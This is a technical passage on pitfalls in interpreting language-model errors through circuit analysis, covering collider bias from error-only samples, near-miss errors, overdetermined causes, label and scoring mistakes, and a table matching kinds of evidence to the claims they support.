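Finding the same component behind every error in a group doesn't establish that the errors share a cause. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks, because they contain largely the same feed-forward layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but less consistent within that task. Researchers should therefore also check a component that recurs across errors on correct answers and on other tasks.

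### Looking only at the errors

Suppose each of two faults occurs independently in 20 percent of inputs, and either one always causes an error. Of 1,000 inputs, 360 will have errors:

| | Fault B present | Fault B absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault A present | 40 wrong | 160 wrong |
| Fault A absent | 160 wrong | 640 right |

Across all inputs, fault B is equally common with and without fault A. Among the errors, fault B occurs in 20 percent of those with fault A and in all of those without it. The correlation between the faults is zero across all inputs but −0.8 among the errors. A researcher who collected only errors might conclude that the faults suppress each other, or that the model has two competing mechanisms, but the pattern comes entirely from leaving out the 640 right answers. Statisticians call this collider bias.

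Looking only at errors also affects measurements inside the network. An error requires a negative margin, so when one head contributes little to the wrong answer, the others must contribute more. Their contributions will therefore tend to be negatively correlated among errors, even if no head affects another.

Adding an equal number of right answers reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With all 360 errors and 360 of the 640 right answers, fault B would occur in 20 percent of inputs with fault A and 31 percent of those without. Giving each sampled right answer a weight of 640/360 restores the true figure of 20 percent in both groups. Zhang and colleagues kept all of GPT-2 Small's errors but only about a tenth of its right answers, so they used weights to correct for this.

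Selecting errors for analysis biases conclusions about how faults or components are related, but not conclusions about each error separately, such as whether an ablation corrects it.

### Errors that almost anything can fix

Most of an accurate model's errors are near misses, because few inputs have margins far below zero. If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2.33 and standard deviation 1, about 1 percent of answers are wrong, and the average margin among those errors is only −0.34.

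Adding random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 to every margin corrects about 29 percent of the errors and breaks only 1.2 percent of the right answers, even though the noise has nothing to do with the task. On 100,000 inputs, it would correct about 290 errors and create about 1,160 new ones. The percentages alone could make the noise look like a well-targeted repair.

Claims about a specific cause therefore need comparisons with right answers that have similar margins and with random interventions, the controls described earlier. Matching by margin isn't always possible. On a subtraction task, Zhang and colleagues found a right answer with a similar margin for only 20 of Llama-3.1 8B's 56 errors.

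Confident errors are more informative than near misses. The same random noise would correct an error with a margin of −1.5 only about once in 740 tries, so if removing one component reliably corrects it, accidental disturbance is an unlikely explanation. However, confident errors may be rare and may have different causes.

### When components share responsibility

A natural definition of the cause of an error is the component whose removal corrects it. This can identify two causes or none:

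| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Margin | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Error 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.2 | −1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.2 |

Removing either head A or head B corrects error 1, so both pass the test and neither can be singled out as the cause. Correcting error 2 requires removing both heads, so neither passes the test alone, although together they are clearly responsible.

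Philosophers call cases like error 2 overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it anyway. Backup heads in a network can hide a cause in a similar way.

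Removing sets of components avoids this problem, but the compute required grows quickly with the size of the sets. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller therefore recommends combining noising, which disrupts a working run, with denoising, which restores a disrupted one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both tests to sort connections into three types:

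| Type | Disrupting one connection | Restoring one connection |
|---|---|---|
| "And": all are needed | Large effect | Little effect |
| "Or": one is enough | Little effect | Large effect |
| Additive: each contributes a share | Some effect | Some effect |

On the name-prediction task, removing two "or" connections did much more damage than removing one, while removing two "and" connections did about as much damage as removing one. The "or" connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function. The method can misclassify connections if its two tests are not equally sensitive, so Chen and colleagues chose the same number of connections from each test.

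Mueller acknowledges that real contributions are often additive, which makes shared causes easier to detect. In error 2, removing head A leaves the answer wrong but raises the margin from −1.8 to −0.3. Measuring the margin shows that A matters, but it doesn't single out one head as the cause, because either head is enough to keep the answer wrong.

Shared causes seem to be especially common when margins are small. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, but small models often stop at the intermediate step and answer Simba. Yavuz took questions that three small models answered correctly and replaced the outputs of 12 neurons with those from a run on a question about the main character. The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of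 32 cases, but never did when the neurons were chosen at random.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the error. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but only 4 of 13 where it was higher. The study is small, and Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. Still, one would expect this pattern, since a smaller margin takes fewer neurons to overcome.

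Causation also isn't always transitive, meaning that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. In another example that Mueller discusses, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Similarly, an early head may change a later head that causes an error without causing the error itself, because the early head may also trigger something that cancels the change. Researchers therefore have to test the early head's effect on the answer directly.

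### Mistakes in the labels and the generator

A program can label every string consistently and still be wrong. Suppose a parentheses checker should reject strings whose depth falls below zero, but instead rejects those whose depth reaches zero before the end. Of the five balanced strings of length 6, it would mislabel `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()` as unbalanced. A model that labeled all five correctly would then appear to make three false positives.

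These "errors" would look like an excellent target for investigation because they share a simple property, persist on fresh inputs and have large negative margins. Removing a component that the model needs to recognise balanced strings might even "correct" them. A second checker that works differently would expose the mistake. For example, it could repeatedly delete `()` and label the string balanced if nothing is left.

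Label mistakes matter most when the model is accurate. If 0.5 percent of labels are wrong and the model is wrong on a different 0.5 percent of inputs, half of its apparent errors are label mistakes. Checking a random sample of errors by hand is therefore worthwhile, even when a program assigned the labels.

The scoring can be wrong even if the labels are right. Zhang and colleagues scored subtraction by comparing the logits of the numbers from 0 to 99, which requires each number to be a single token. They left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the task because these models split numbers into digits, so their correct answers could fall outside the list. If these models had been included, some of their apparent arithmetic errors would have been scoring errors.

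The way a test handles ties can also affect its results. In most of their name-prediction tests, Zhang and colleagues gave ties to the name with the lower token number, which has nothing to do with correctness. In their case study, they gave ties to the recipient's name, which is always the right answer. Yavuz found that exact ties are frequent in low-precision arithmetic. When Yavuz stopped counting ties as changed answers, the number of Qwen3-1.7B's questions with two separate sufficient subsets fell from four to three.

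### What each kind of evidence supports

The table lists the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports, assuming that the labels are correct and the result holds on inputs that played no part in finding it:

| Evidence | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is higher in one bucket | The model makes more errors on these inputs | Whether the property that defines the bucket matters |
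| An edit changes the answer in matched pairs | Something that the edit changed affects the answer | Which change matters, and where in the network |
| A classifier can read the right answer from the model's internal state | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Removing a component corrects more errors than random removals do, and breaks few right answers with similar margins | These errors depend on the component | Whether the component is faulty, and whether others share responsibility |
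| Copying in a component's output from a matched input changes the answer as expected, while outputs from unrelated inputs don't | The component carries information that affects this answer | How it computes that information |
| A proposed mechanism correctly predicts new errors that its rivals don't, and interventions on it change them | The mechanism explains errors of this kind better than the tested rivals | Untested rivals, and errors of other kinds |

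The requirement about unrelated inputs is easy to overlook. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' outputs with their outputs from other capital questions changed almost nothing. These outputs were nearly constant, so the model depended on the neurons but got no detectable information from them about the particular country.

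Prediction alone doesn't justify the last claim in the table. The sign-matching heads in the previous section predicted which models would follow the nesting rule, but they made those models follow it less well. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A successful prediction can encourage this false confidence if nobody has tested the proposed cause.
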